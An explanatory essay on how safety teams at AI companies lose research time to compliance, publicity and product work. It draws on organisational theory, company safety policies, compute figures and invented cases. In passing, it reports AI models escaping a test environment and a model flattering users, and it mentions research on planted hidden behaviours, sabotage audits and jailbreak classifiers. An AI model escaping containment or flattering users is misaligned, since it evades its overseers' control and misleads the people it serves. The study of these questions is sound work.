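# How safety teams inside AI companies are drawn into compliance, public relations and capabilities work

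## What safety teams in AI companies do

The companies that build the most capable AI models have safety teams, whose stated job is to reduce the harm those models might do. Some members work on immediate dangers, such as a customer asking a chatbot how to make a weapon, and others on the possibility that a future system will work against the people running it. The company pays them, owns the models they study and sets the launch dates they work to. A good part of what they produce is also useful to its lawyers, press office and product managers. A researcher who joined to study the control of future systems can spend much of the year on legal paperwork, publicity or product improvements.

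"Safety" covers jobs with little in common day to day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, groups its plans under security, alignment, safeguards and policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is organized by stages in a model's life: sealed-off test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during in-house use, protection against misuse after release, and a procedure for incidents. To understand where people's time goes, it is more useful to ask what each job produces in a week, who in the company is waiting for it, and how soon anyone can tell whether it is good.

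### The kinds of work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably pursue what people intend. Anthropic's alignment team describes its job on the *Alignment Science Blog* as "steering and controlling future powerful AI systems", along with understanding and evaluating their risks. It posted nineteen articles there between January and July 2026. For one, AuditBench, researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models to compare methods of detecting them. Another presents a technique for training a model to report habits it picked up during earlier training.

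A week of this work produces some experimental runs and perhaps part of a draft, and the results are mostly wanted by other researchers. Their value can take years to show. A method for catching deceptive models can be proven only when such a model appears, and until then the team has to practise on stand-ins like the 56 models in AuditBench. A manager who compares teams at the end of a quarter can't count the accidents that a paper prevented, and the number of papers is a poor substitute. Some results are useful sooner. In January 2026 the same team tested whether Anthropic's own pre-release audits would catch a model trained to commit overt sabotage, and a result like that is useful at the next launch.

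Tests for dangerous abilities take much less time than alignment research, and they can change a launch plan in under a month, which few alignment papers do. Staff work out how someone could use a model to do severe harm, write tasks that resemble the steps, and measure how far the model gets. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the duties reported by SiliconANGLE (2025) included developing threat models (accounts of who might do what with the system), running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. A week's work produces scores and a judgement about which side of a threshold the model falls on, and executives want that judgement before a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days, together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude "last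 night" that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. By September 1 the company had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* places the model over the threshold and attaches stronger safeguards to its release.

Safeguards against misuse are the machinery around a model once people are using it. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it keeps its policy's history, describes a plan from October 2024 with four layers:

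1. Access controls, which fit the safeguards to the kind of user.
2. Classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers as they pass.
3. Slower monitoring, which examines answers in more depth afterwards.
4. Detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), with a rapid response when one appears.

Part of a safety team's weekly work is retraining classifiers, patching jailbreaks and clearing a queue of cases. Product managers want this work done because they cannot safely sell the model without it, but they also want the safeguards to leave harmless requests alone. Failures can show within hours. Companies use similar systems to monitor the AI agents they run internally. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released that September, the company's after-the-fact monitoring flags about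 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers, who have to read them regardless of what research was planned.

Post-training is the stage after initial training in which developers turn a model that is good at continuing text into an assistant that follows instructions, declines some of them and keeps a consistent manner. A week's work produces new training examples or a new way of scoring answers, and then a new version of the model to compare with the last one. Product teams want this work at least as much as safety teams do, and both see its effect by the next release.

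This is also where safety and product work are hardest to separate. The oldest entry on the Alignment Science Blog, from April 2022, is about training an assistant to be "more helpful and harmless" with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's preferences between answers to steer training. The same procedure served both helpfulness, which sells the product, and harmlessness, which is a safety goal. *Teaching Claude Why*, published on the blog four years later, is about how well safety training carries over to new situations. This is alignment research, but its findings are also clearly useful to whoever trains the next commercial model.

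Safety teams also write policies and reports. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability could open new routes to such harm and needs safeguards during development as well. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Teams revise the framework occasionally but write a new card for each new model. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover its deployed models together, every three to six months.

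A week of this work produces draft sections, tables of results and replies to reviewers' comments. Lawyers and executives need these by a launch or a date set in a statute. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company knows right away whether it has met a duty to publish, but it takes longer to find out whether the document made anyone safer, and fewer people inside the company have a reason to ask.

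Policy and communications work turns what the technical staff know into briefings, public posts and proposals for legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* is a typical example. It proposes that governments set security requirements for AI developers and users, and it draws on the company's investigation of an incident in which its own models got out of a test environment. Government-affairs staff cannot write such a proposal alone, so they need hours of help from the people who understood the incident. The work proves useful when a legislator takes up the proposal or a journalist calls.

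Unlike alignment research, a safety team's other jobs mostly come with a deadline and a colleague who will complain if it slips. Those jobs are no less worthwhile for that, and a test that catches a dangerous ability before release may prevent more harm than a year of papers. But when the same people do both kinds of work, the task with the deadline tends to go first unless a manager protects the other. The deadlines are also getting closer together. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary newsletter on OpenAI's reorganisation in the summer of 2026, quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, reportedly told staff that demands on safety keep increasing because the company trains models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly in turn".

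### What a team depends on

A safety team has little control over the resources it needs. Executives decide how many people it can hire and which projects they work on, so a team can keep its name and headcount while its members spend their time on other work.

Computing power, or "compute", is the next constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. A safety team shares its company's supply with everyone else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety has to come from one of the other two. In Gan's baseline, taking the extra compute from customers, and taking more of it early, lowers the probability of catastrophe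 from 75 to 51 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption, so the result is better read as an argument that the split matters than as a forecast.

Few figures show how much compute safety teams receive. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to see how AI developers allocate compute, and it released a snapshot of its own allocation. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in the single week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic also cautions, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a weak guide to total effort. OpenAI made a much larger pledge, 20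 percent of its compute, when it announced its Superalignment team in 2023, but the team was dissolved in May 2024, according to TNW.

Access to models is the main thing an in-house job offers that a university cannot. Employees can study a system before its release, and some can look at its training data and internal workings. In the same September post, Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators and give them access to systems and data "comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". The company grants this access and can narrow it, sometimes for good reasons, since every extra person who can reach a model's files is a security risk.

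Safety teams also need permission to publish. An outside assessment gives some idea of how much a company may hold back. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from the write-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted. Employees have no such right by default, although Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

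### Who decides on a release

Safety work also depends on having a say in whether a model is released, so reporting lines matter. Anthropic's are easier to trace because version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, describes them step by step. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The officer also approves relevant release decisions and oversees whether the work has sufficient resources.

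The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make much of the risk unavoidable anyway. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sells shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

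A researcher on the safety team therefore supplies the evidence, but more senior people have the power to stop a release. The researcher can also report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if necessary, to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. Anthropic concedes that work on its published safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and gives this as a reason for publishing the goals.

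OpenAI also separates advice from decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. In day-to-day management, the leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company statement in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The safety teams come under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. In Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Chen said the purpose was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. That role is a real advantage, but the arrangement also gives the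 executive who answers for research progress authority over the safety staff's time.

Leaders sometimes use their power to slow development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. But some of the people best able to do that work would otherwise be doing alignment research.

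What steps lead safety teams from alignment research to compliance, publicity and product work? How often does this happen, and how can outsiders tell when companies disclose so little about how their staff spend their time? If a company moves its safety researchers to other work, is that good evidence that it never valued safety much, or would a company that cared a great deal about safety sometimes do the same?

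## What counts as co-optation and what does not

A company co-opts a safety team when it keeps the team's people or name but redirects their work to other purposes. People use "co-optation" for anything from a cynical publicity hire to a few busy weeks before a launch, and most mean it as an accusation. A stricter definition has to start from the older meaning, which sociologists developed to describe outsiders and which only partly fits employees.

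### Selznick's outsiders

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its standard meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a book about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that developed a river valley and generated electricity. He defined it, as quoted in Betz's *Philip Selznick* (1964), as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. Local institutions could have blocked the Authority's work, so it took possible opponents into its decision-making and made concessions to them. Under its "grass roots" policy, it treated those institutions as if they were the people of the region.

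Selznick called co-optation formal when an agency needed the public to accept its authority, and informal when it was adjusting to pressure from particular groups with local power. In both cases, the people an organisation lets in to gain support can change what it does. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* uses five years of performance data from 500 organisations to argue that outside partners can bias an organisation's actions towards its more advantaged clients.

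Safety researchers have much less bargaining power than a local institution that joins an agency's board. The institution keeps its own members and money, and can leave with them. A researcher usually joins a company alone, seldom has a say in its policy, and loses access to its models and computing power on leaving. Few researchers are famous enough to damage the company by resigning publicly.

The employer also has a right to direct its staff, which the Authority did not have over local institutions. A bank does not co-opt its accountants by giving them different accounts. Co-optation of outsiders is best looked for when they are brought in, but for employees that is just hiring. The suspicious event comes later, when their work changes but they keep the reputation built on their earlier work.

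Employees may also have mixed loyalties. *Crossroads Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* describes "tempered radicals", people committed both to their organisation and to a cause that may conflict with its dominant culture. The term could describe a safety researcher who wants the company to do well but fears what it is building. If such a researcher volunteers for launch work, it is hard to say whether the company has co-opted their time.

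A more recent definition needs less adapting. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, describes co-optation in social movements as "the appropriation of actors and ideas to support unintended agendas", with no mention of leadership or threats. Guevara Fino also reports an objection from other scholars that using the concept means judging activists morally, in terms that have little to do with their own experience. Calling safety researchers "co-opted" could do the same, since it sounds a lot like calling them sell-outs. Guevara Fino replies that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms, and researchers may well do so too. But an outsider can describe what a company has done with a team without judging its members' integrity.

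### Four conditions

For a safety team inside an AI company, co-optation requires all of the following:

1. The team had a mandate to do safety research.
2. Most of its work has moved to another end, such as compliance, publicity or product improvement, and has stayed there for longer than one launch.
3. The company still gets credit from the team's name or staff, as if the research were going on.
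4. The company's interests caused the move, and the results of the research did not.

One way to check that each condition is needed is to drop it and see whether the word still fits.

Whether a safety team has been co-opted depends partly on its mandate. If a company hires ten people to write system cards and they write system cards, it has taken nothing away from research, even though it gets credit for the work and its interests set the tasks. A promise is enough to create a mandate. Someone recruited to study deceptive models but assigned to customer safeguards on the first day has lost a research job, even though no research had begun. The relevant mandate is the one in place when people joined or when the company announced the team. Otherwise, a company could undo any co-optation by rewriting job descriptions after moving the staff.

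A company that boasts about its safety team's research benefits from the publicity, but it has not co-opted the team unless the team's work itself shifts to other ends. The thresholds of "most" of the team's time and "longer than one launch" are conventions, and a team that loses 45 percent of its time for a year may suffer badly without meeting them. Some threshold is necessary, though, because every research job includes a few reports and meetings. One test of whether a task serves another end is whether someone who cared only about the team's original mandate would choose to do it now. That person would write up an experiment, but would probably not help with the fourth draft of a press release.

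The need for continuing credit is easier to dispute, since a company that publicly shuts its alignment team and moves everyone to product work ends the research just as surely as one that does it quietly. The distinction might not matter to someone who cares only about the amount of research, but it matters to recruits, who choose employers partly on what they believe the safety team is doing, and to officials, who decide how closely to supervise companies partly on the same basis. An announced closure lets them adjust, while a team that survives in name leaves them relying on work that has stopped. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) observed that organisations assign value to "safety departments" and similar units "whether or not these units contribute measurably to the production of outputs".

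The cause matters because teams change direction for good scientific reasons. A group might spend two years on a method for reading a model's internal workings, find that it fails on larger models, and turn to writing tests for product launches because the tests look more useful. The group keeps its name and credit while its work changes, but no one has co-opted it. An emergency can also change a team's work without co-opting the team. Any alignment researchers who helped to strengthen safeguards during OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 lost research time to a danger that they would have had to take seriously under their own mandate.

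### Intent and displacement

In Selznick's definition, the organisation absorbs people to avert a threat. The four conditions do not require a purpose, because a company's interests can redirect a team without anyone deciding that they should.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes how this happened to AI ethics staff interviewed at technology companies. The staff had little authority over products, but they could get changes made by presenting a concern as a regulatory or product-quality issue. This narrowed their work and left little capacity for other ethical problems. Each choice of argument was sensible, and no executive had to forbid other work. The paper also quotes Waldman, who argues that company structures constrain privacy staff so much that their work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests". Ethics and privacy work differ from alignment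 research, so this is evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it is common in alignment teams.

Displacement, a simpler idea, is the loss of alignment research time to other duties, which timesheets could in principle measure. Co-opting an alignment team always involves some displacement, but a team can lose a lot of research time without being co-opted. A team that spends six weeks on a launch and then returns to its experiments has lost six weeks of research, but it hasn't been co-opted. A company that announces "our alignment researchers will be doing compliance until we hire more people" has displaced their research, perhaps for a long time, but it isn't taking credit for research that has stopped.

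Frequent deadlines alone can turn displacement into co-optation. With release cycles as short as OpenAI's have reportedly become, the next launch can begin before a team has recovered from the last. Even if no manager ever asks for more than six weeks at a time, after a year most of the team's work has moved, the company still describes it as a research group, and all four conditions for co-optation hold.

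Intent still matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. If deadlines are the cause, hiring technical writers should give the researchers their time back. But if executives want the researchers on the product, the hours the writers free up will go to the product too.

### Related terms and ordinary changes

Decoupling, also Meyer and Rowan's term, is a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its people do. They argue that laws, professions and public opinion lead people to expect certain departments and procedures, and that an organisation with these gains acceptance and resources whether or not they work. But general rules often suit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would expose this. Managers therefore inspect little, keep goals vague and leave staff to work out the practical details among themselves. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore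 information on their cure rates. Such organisations run largely on the confidence and good faith of people inside and outside them, so decoupling does not require fraud.

A co-opted team does something other than what its name suggests, which makes co-optation one of many kinds of decoupling. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) draw on earlier theory to separate gaps between policy and practice from gaps between means and ends. A company has the first kind of gap if it promises to test every model and then skips the tests. It has the second if it runs every test it promised but the tests could never detect the danger. Neither failure involves moving researchers to other work. A safety team can also do excellent research that nobody consults before a release, and this may have been true since the team was founded. Co-optation requires a change from an earlier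 state, or at least a departure from what the company promised.

Ethics washing and safetywashing are about what a company tells people. Ali and colleagues quote a definition of ethics washing as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". Safetywashing is presenting work as safety progress when it mainly serves capabilities or reputation. Researchers can check some of these claims by measuring whether scores on a safety benchmark rise with general ability. A product group that never had a safety mandate can safetywash by advertising a more accurate model as a safety breakthrough. A company can also co-opt a team without safetywashing the new work, for example by moving the researchers to a product, making no safety claims about what they do there, and leaving the old team's web page up.

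Most changes to a safety team's work are not co-optation. Ali and colleagues call constant reorganisation a staple of Agile development, a way of building products through small modular tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. In companies that work this way, giving safety researchers a new manager is weak evidence of co-optation. Moving researchers to other work is ordinary reallocation if the new work serves the same mandate, or if the company stops taking credit for the old work.

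Closing a failed project is also ordinary, but alignment research takes so long to show results that failure is hard to recognise. A closure looks less like co-optation if the researchers would have stopped the project on the same evidence, and even less so if their time went to other research.

Researchers also change projects because they get bored or find a different problem more interesting. Such a change is voluntary if they could have continued the old work with similar resources and status. If the company had already cut the old project's computing power to a tenth and was offering plenty for post-training, a researcher's request to transfer is weak evidence that the move was voluntary.

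### Five invented cases

A researcher who studies whether models deceive their testers moves to post-training at the company's request and spends eight months training a model not to flatter users. The company still lists the researcher on the safety team, but it wanted a better product after users complained that the model praised everything they wrote. Even so, a model that tells people what they want to hear fails them in just the way alignment research tries to prevent, so the work may still fall within the safety team's mandate. The researcher's next assignment would help show whether it does. If the researcher goes on to test whether the same training also makes models more honest with their testers, the flattery work was alignment research done for a commercial reason. If the next task is to make the answers shorter and the jokes better, the company has probably moved the researcher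 into product development.

Suppose an evaluator joins an AI company to invent tests for dangerous abilities, but spends 35 of the year's 46 working weeks on system cards, rerunning last year's tests, filling in tables and answering lawyers' comments. The cards have to be ready for each launch, and the company cites its evaluation research when it describes its approach to safety. The research has suffered displacement, and all four conditions for co-optation hold for this one person, even if nobody planned it and the cards are very useful to the public. This would not count as co-optation if the evaluator had spent most of those weeks designing new tests that the cards then reported, because the cards would then be a way to publish the evaluator's research.

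The next company dissolves a safety team of twelve and places its members in product groups, where they keep the same projects, computing power and freedom to publish. This case is likely to get the worst headlines of the five, but it is not co-optation, because the researchers are still doing the same safety work. It could become co-optation later if the new managers start to fill the researchers' time with product tasks while the company keeps citing their safety research.

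In the fourth case, a team doubles in size while its research hours halve. Suppose it starts with 20 people who each work 40 hours a week and spend 30 of them on research, for a total of 600 research hours. A year later it has 40 people and 300 research hours, so research has fallen from 75 percent of the team's time to about 19 percent. Hiring the newcomers for compliance would not explain the drop, because even if the original 20 do all the remaining research, they average only 15 hours each, half of what they did before. If the rest of the team's time went to customer and legal deadlines, and the company cites the doubled headcount as proof of its commitment to research, this is a clear case of co-optation, although an outsider counting staff would take it for good news.

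In the final case, a well-known safety lead with a research group of ten gets a grander title and a schedule of conferences and meetings with officials, but no staff. The group's projects end. Meyer and Rowan give a similar example, in which a university hires a Nobel Prize winner whose name can attract grants and better students, even though the money could have bought more teaching if spent differently. If the company proposed the change, the safety lead's case meets every condition for co-optation. If the lead was tired of management and asked for the role, it doesn't. If the company had instead hired a famous outsider into the same job with no promise of research, the appointment might be just as ceremonial, but there would have been no research to redirect.

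### Cases without a clear verdict

Co-optation is hardest to judge when a team's mandate is broad. If a company set up a team "to make our models safe", then safeguards, system cards and much of post-training all fall within its job. The company could move people between them for years, whenever it suited the business, without departing from the mandate. Job advertisements and the team's early projects are some evidence of what the company led people to expect, but fair-minded observers could interpret them differently.

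A project can also end for more than one reason. It may produce disappointing results in the same month that a product group asks for its staff. The company can then truthfully say that the research was failing, even if the project would have had another year had nobody wanted the researchers elsewhere. Unless someone wrote down the reasons at the time, there may be no evidence to settle why it ended.

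In the hardest case to classify, a safety team keeps its mandate and all its research hours. Over three years, its members notice that projects which might also improve the product get computing power within days, while others wait months, so they learn to propose the first kind. The projects are all real alignment research, and the researchers chose them. But nobody works any longer on the problems with no commercial use, which may include the most dangerous ones. By the four conditions, the company has co-opted the team only if the team's mandate named those problems.

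## Compliance work: how legal and policy duties take up researchers' time

Compliance work is the testing, writing and record-keeping that a company does to meet a law, a contract or its own published policy. Researchers do much of it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The report, which Anthropic released in October 2025, covers the risk that its deployed models might act on their own in ways that help cause a catastrophe. Four people wrote it and two colleagues reviewed it. Several of the six are alignment researchers who usually run experiments.

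Compliance work begins when a new law or a company's public promise requires a document by a certain date. Lawyers can check the wording, but they cannot say whether a model can hide its reasoning from its monitors, so the job goes to the researchers who study that question. Missing the deadline delays a launch or brings questions from a regulator, while nobody outside the team notices when an experiment is postponed.

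### Why the measured task wins

Economists have a standard model of this problem, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted partly to explain why so many employers pay a flat salary when bonuses should make people work harder. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, so the teachers spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

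In the simplest version, an employee divides time between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour, and the employer can measure the results of only one. On a flat salary, the employee has no reason to favour either task and will split the time as asked. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the employee will spend all their time on it, because only those hours earn extra. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do better to pay no bonus.

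Real researchers also care about their work, which weakens the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has 40 hours a week and divides them between *d* hours on documents and *r* on research to maximize *m*√*d* + *v*√*r*. The weights *m* and *v* stand for everything that makes each task worth doing, including interest, praise and promotion. The square roots mean that each further hour on a task adds less than the one before. The best split has *r*/*d* = (*v*/*m*)², so equal weights give each task 20 hours. If the company then doubles the weight on documents without changing the weight on research, research falls to 8 hours and documents rise to 32.

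Working on system cards brings safety researchers rewards that can motivate them as a bonus would, even though they aren't paid extra for it. A launch can't go ahead until the card is finished, executives read it, and researchers can easily point to it at their next performance review.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest remedies. An employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, which is hard when the reward is permission to launch a product. Or it can split the tasks into separate jobs, so that one group does the measurable work and another does only research. Separating the jobs is difficult for safety teams because the measurable work also requires research expertise. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than 65 pages and rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely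 to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. A technical writer could edit that argument, but the evidence for it has to come from people who do alignment research. AI systems can take over some of the checking, and the report includes a review of its risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

### How releases add up

How much research time a team loses depends heavily on how many deadlines it has. A hypothetical team of 20 people who each work 1,800 hours a year has 36,000 hours in total. If every model release needs 3,000 hours of tests and documents, each one takes up a twelfth of the team's year.

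| Releases a year | Hours on tests and documents | Hours left for research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 67% |
| 6 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 50% |
| 9 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 25% |
| 12 | 36,000 | 0 | 0% |

The team does 15,000 fewer hours of research in the third row than in the first, although nobody on it has changed jobs and no manager has cut the research budget. To meet nine deadlines and still do 24,000 hours of research, it would need 51,000 hours a year, which takes 29 people (28 would be 600 hours short). This assumes that nine qualified evaluators are available to hire and that training them takes none of the original team's time.

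The other way to protect research time is to spend fewer hours on each release. To fit nine releases into the original 12,000 hours, the team would have to cut the work on each one from 3,000 hours to about 1,333. Automating tests and reusing parts of the last system card could save some of those hours. But old tests become less informative as models become more capable. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly. The company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

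Counting hours can also understate the loss, because interruptions harm research. Nine releases a year is about one every six weeks. If each release occupies the whole team for four of those weeks, nobody gets more than two weeks in a row for an experiment.

### Anthropic and its own policy

Companies don't publish how their researchers spend their time, but one employee has written at length about how a safety policy affects the people who carry it out. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. It committed to pause if it could not do this in time. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other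 companies have since adopted similar ones.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy for version 3.0 and published a long personal explanation the day it came out, February 24, 2026. He had helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023 and had worked on the policy full time at Anthropic since January 2025.

Karnofsky argues that people who care about safety often do much of the work these policies create, so a policy that demands a great deal of effort for a modest benefit risks diverting them from what ought to be their top priorities. He adds that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and forget its purpose. Karnofsky gives no figures for the hours lost, and he was defending a change he had spent a year pushing for. His account is good evidence that someone well placed to see the problem took it seriously, but it gives little idea of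 how large the problem was.

To reach the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against the theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), especially limits on how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought those limits were a reasonable bet, but worried that the company had underinvested in many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. In the multitask model's terms, the policy had raised the reward for one kind of security work, and other kinds got less effort as a result.

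The higher levels caused a different distortion. Most people took them to mean that Anthropic would need to protect its models from state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development or nearly doing so. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of it. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but the researchers assessing the models worked under that pressure.

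Karnofsky also describes what the policy achieved, which is some of the best evidence in favour of compliance work. Anthropic's researchers gave priority to its screening system, Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy called for strong resistance to jailbreaks. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the production systems and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide whom to exempt. Partner companies that serve the models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Many of these people were busy with other work, but because the company had publicly committed to the goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could get each department to cooperate. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy, though he is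 unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

The other success is the report Anthropic wrote when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to explain to its board and the public why it believed the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that collecting the evidence in one place made it much easier to see where the safeguards were weakest. The report was also useful later. When someone proposed to change the classifiers or grant an exemption, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

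Karnofsky calls this kind of commitment a "forcing function" because it makes a company do something it would otherwise keep putting off. In his experience, the best ones set ambitious but achievable targets. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be achievable, but protection against states looked unachievable, so staff could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He thinks the penalty for missing a target need not be severe, because public embarrassment, annoyed executives and a worse performance review are enough to get most things done.

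A forcing function makes one task more rewarding, so people spend more time on it. The same mechanism displaces research. The shift is good for safety if the task is more valuable than what people would have done instead, which policy writers have to guess in advance.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved the hardest requirements into the recommendations for industry. It kept its existing safeguards but dropped the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Critics were still objecting to that change in a public statement in November 2026. Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it will publicly grade its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the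 hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

The new policy saves researchers time in some ways and takes it up in others. Anthropic no longer has to prepare for safeguards that it considers unachievable. It has also dropped a promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case", a full argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Karnofsky says that for each goal on the Roadmap, staff asked whether they could reduce risk more by putting their energy elsewhere. But the Risk Reports add a recurring deadline, even when there are no launches. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals on its Roadmap. That would protect research only if the company counted the hours spent on those goals as well as the number of people assigned to them.

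### Compliance as a bargaining tool

Safety staff sometimes choose to take on compliance work because a legal requirement is the best argument they have. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half of them said they took guidance from legal and policy staff and set their priorities by regulatory risk. One explained that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

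The interviewees had little else to bargain with. One scientist, whose team was brought in before an important launch, recalled being told that there were three months left, that it didn't matter what the team found, and that they should do their best. Another got a fairness measure built into the company's testing platform, but then found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Some had more success after a scandal had frightened the executives.

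Three of the interviewees complained that a significant part of their team's goals had shifted to legal compliance, which left too few people for other work, such as explaining the systems to users and giving users more control. One of them, who had worked on explanations before the change, said the team was now doing the right thing for the business and for compliance, but not for "the people who are actually going to be using these products". A manager said that fairness work had "virtually no way" of going ahead if it would hurt the product and there was no legal risk in leaving it undone.

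Three people out of 26 is too few to estimate how common this is, and the interviews didn't include staff who do only research. But the three cases are a warning for alignment researchers who are tempted to justify a project by its usefulness for the next regulatory filing. That argument may well get them the computing power, but their managers will then expect them to deliver the filing.

Companies also help to decide what compliance means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this argument from American employment discrimination laws, which left their central terms vague. As Ahlawat and colleagues summarise it, employers filled the gap with their own interpretation, and the ceremonial offices and procedures they set up undermined the law. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, describes how the same thing can happen in privacy law. Judges first mention a company's procedures in their decisions,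 then treat them as relevant to whether the company complied, and may eventually accept them as compliance. European privacy law, for example, lets a company process personal data if it has "legitimate interests" in doing so. The law barely defines those interests, so the company's own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to define them.

AI companies have had a similar influence on the rules for frontier models. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks like its own helped inform the laws of California and New York and the European code, and it counts this as a success. According to Karnofsky, this happens because governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Good practice may spread this way, as Anthropic hoped. But researchers who draft a framework at one company this year may also determine what researchers elsewhere have to write for years, including any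 parts that turn out to be useless.

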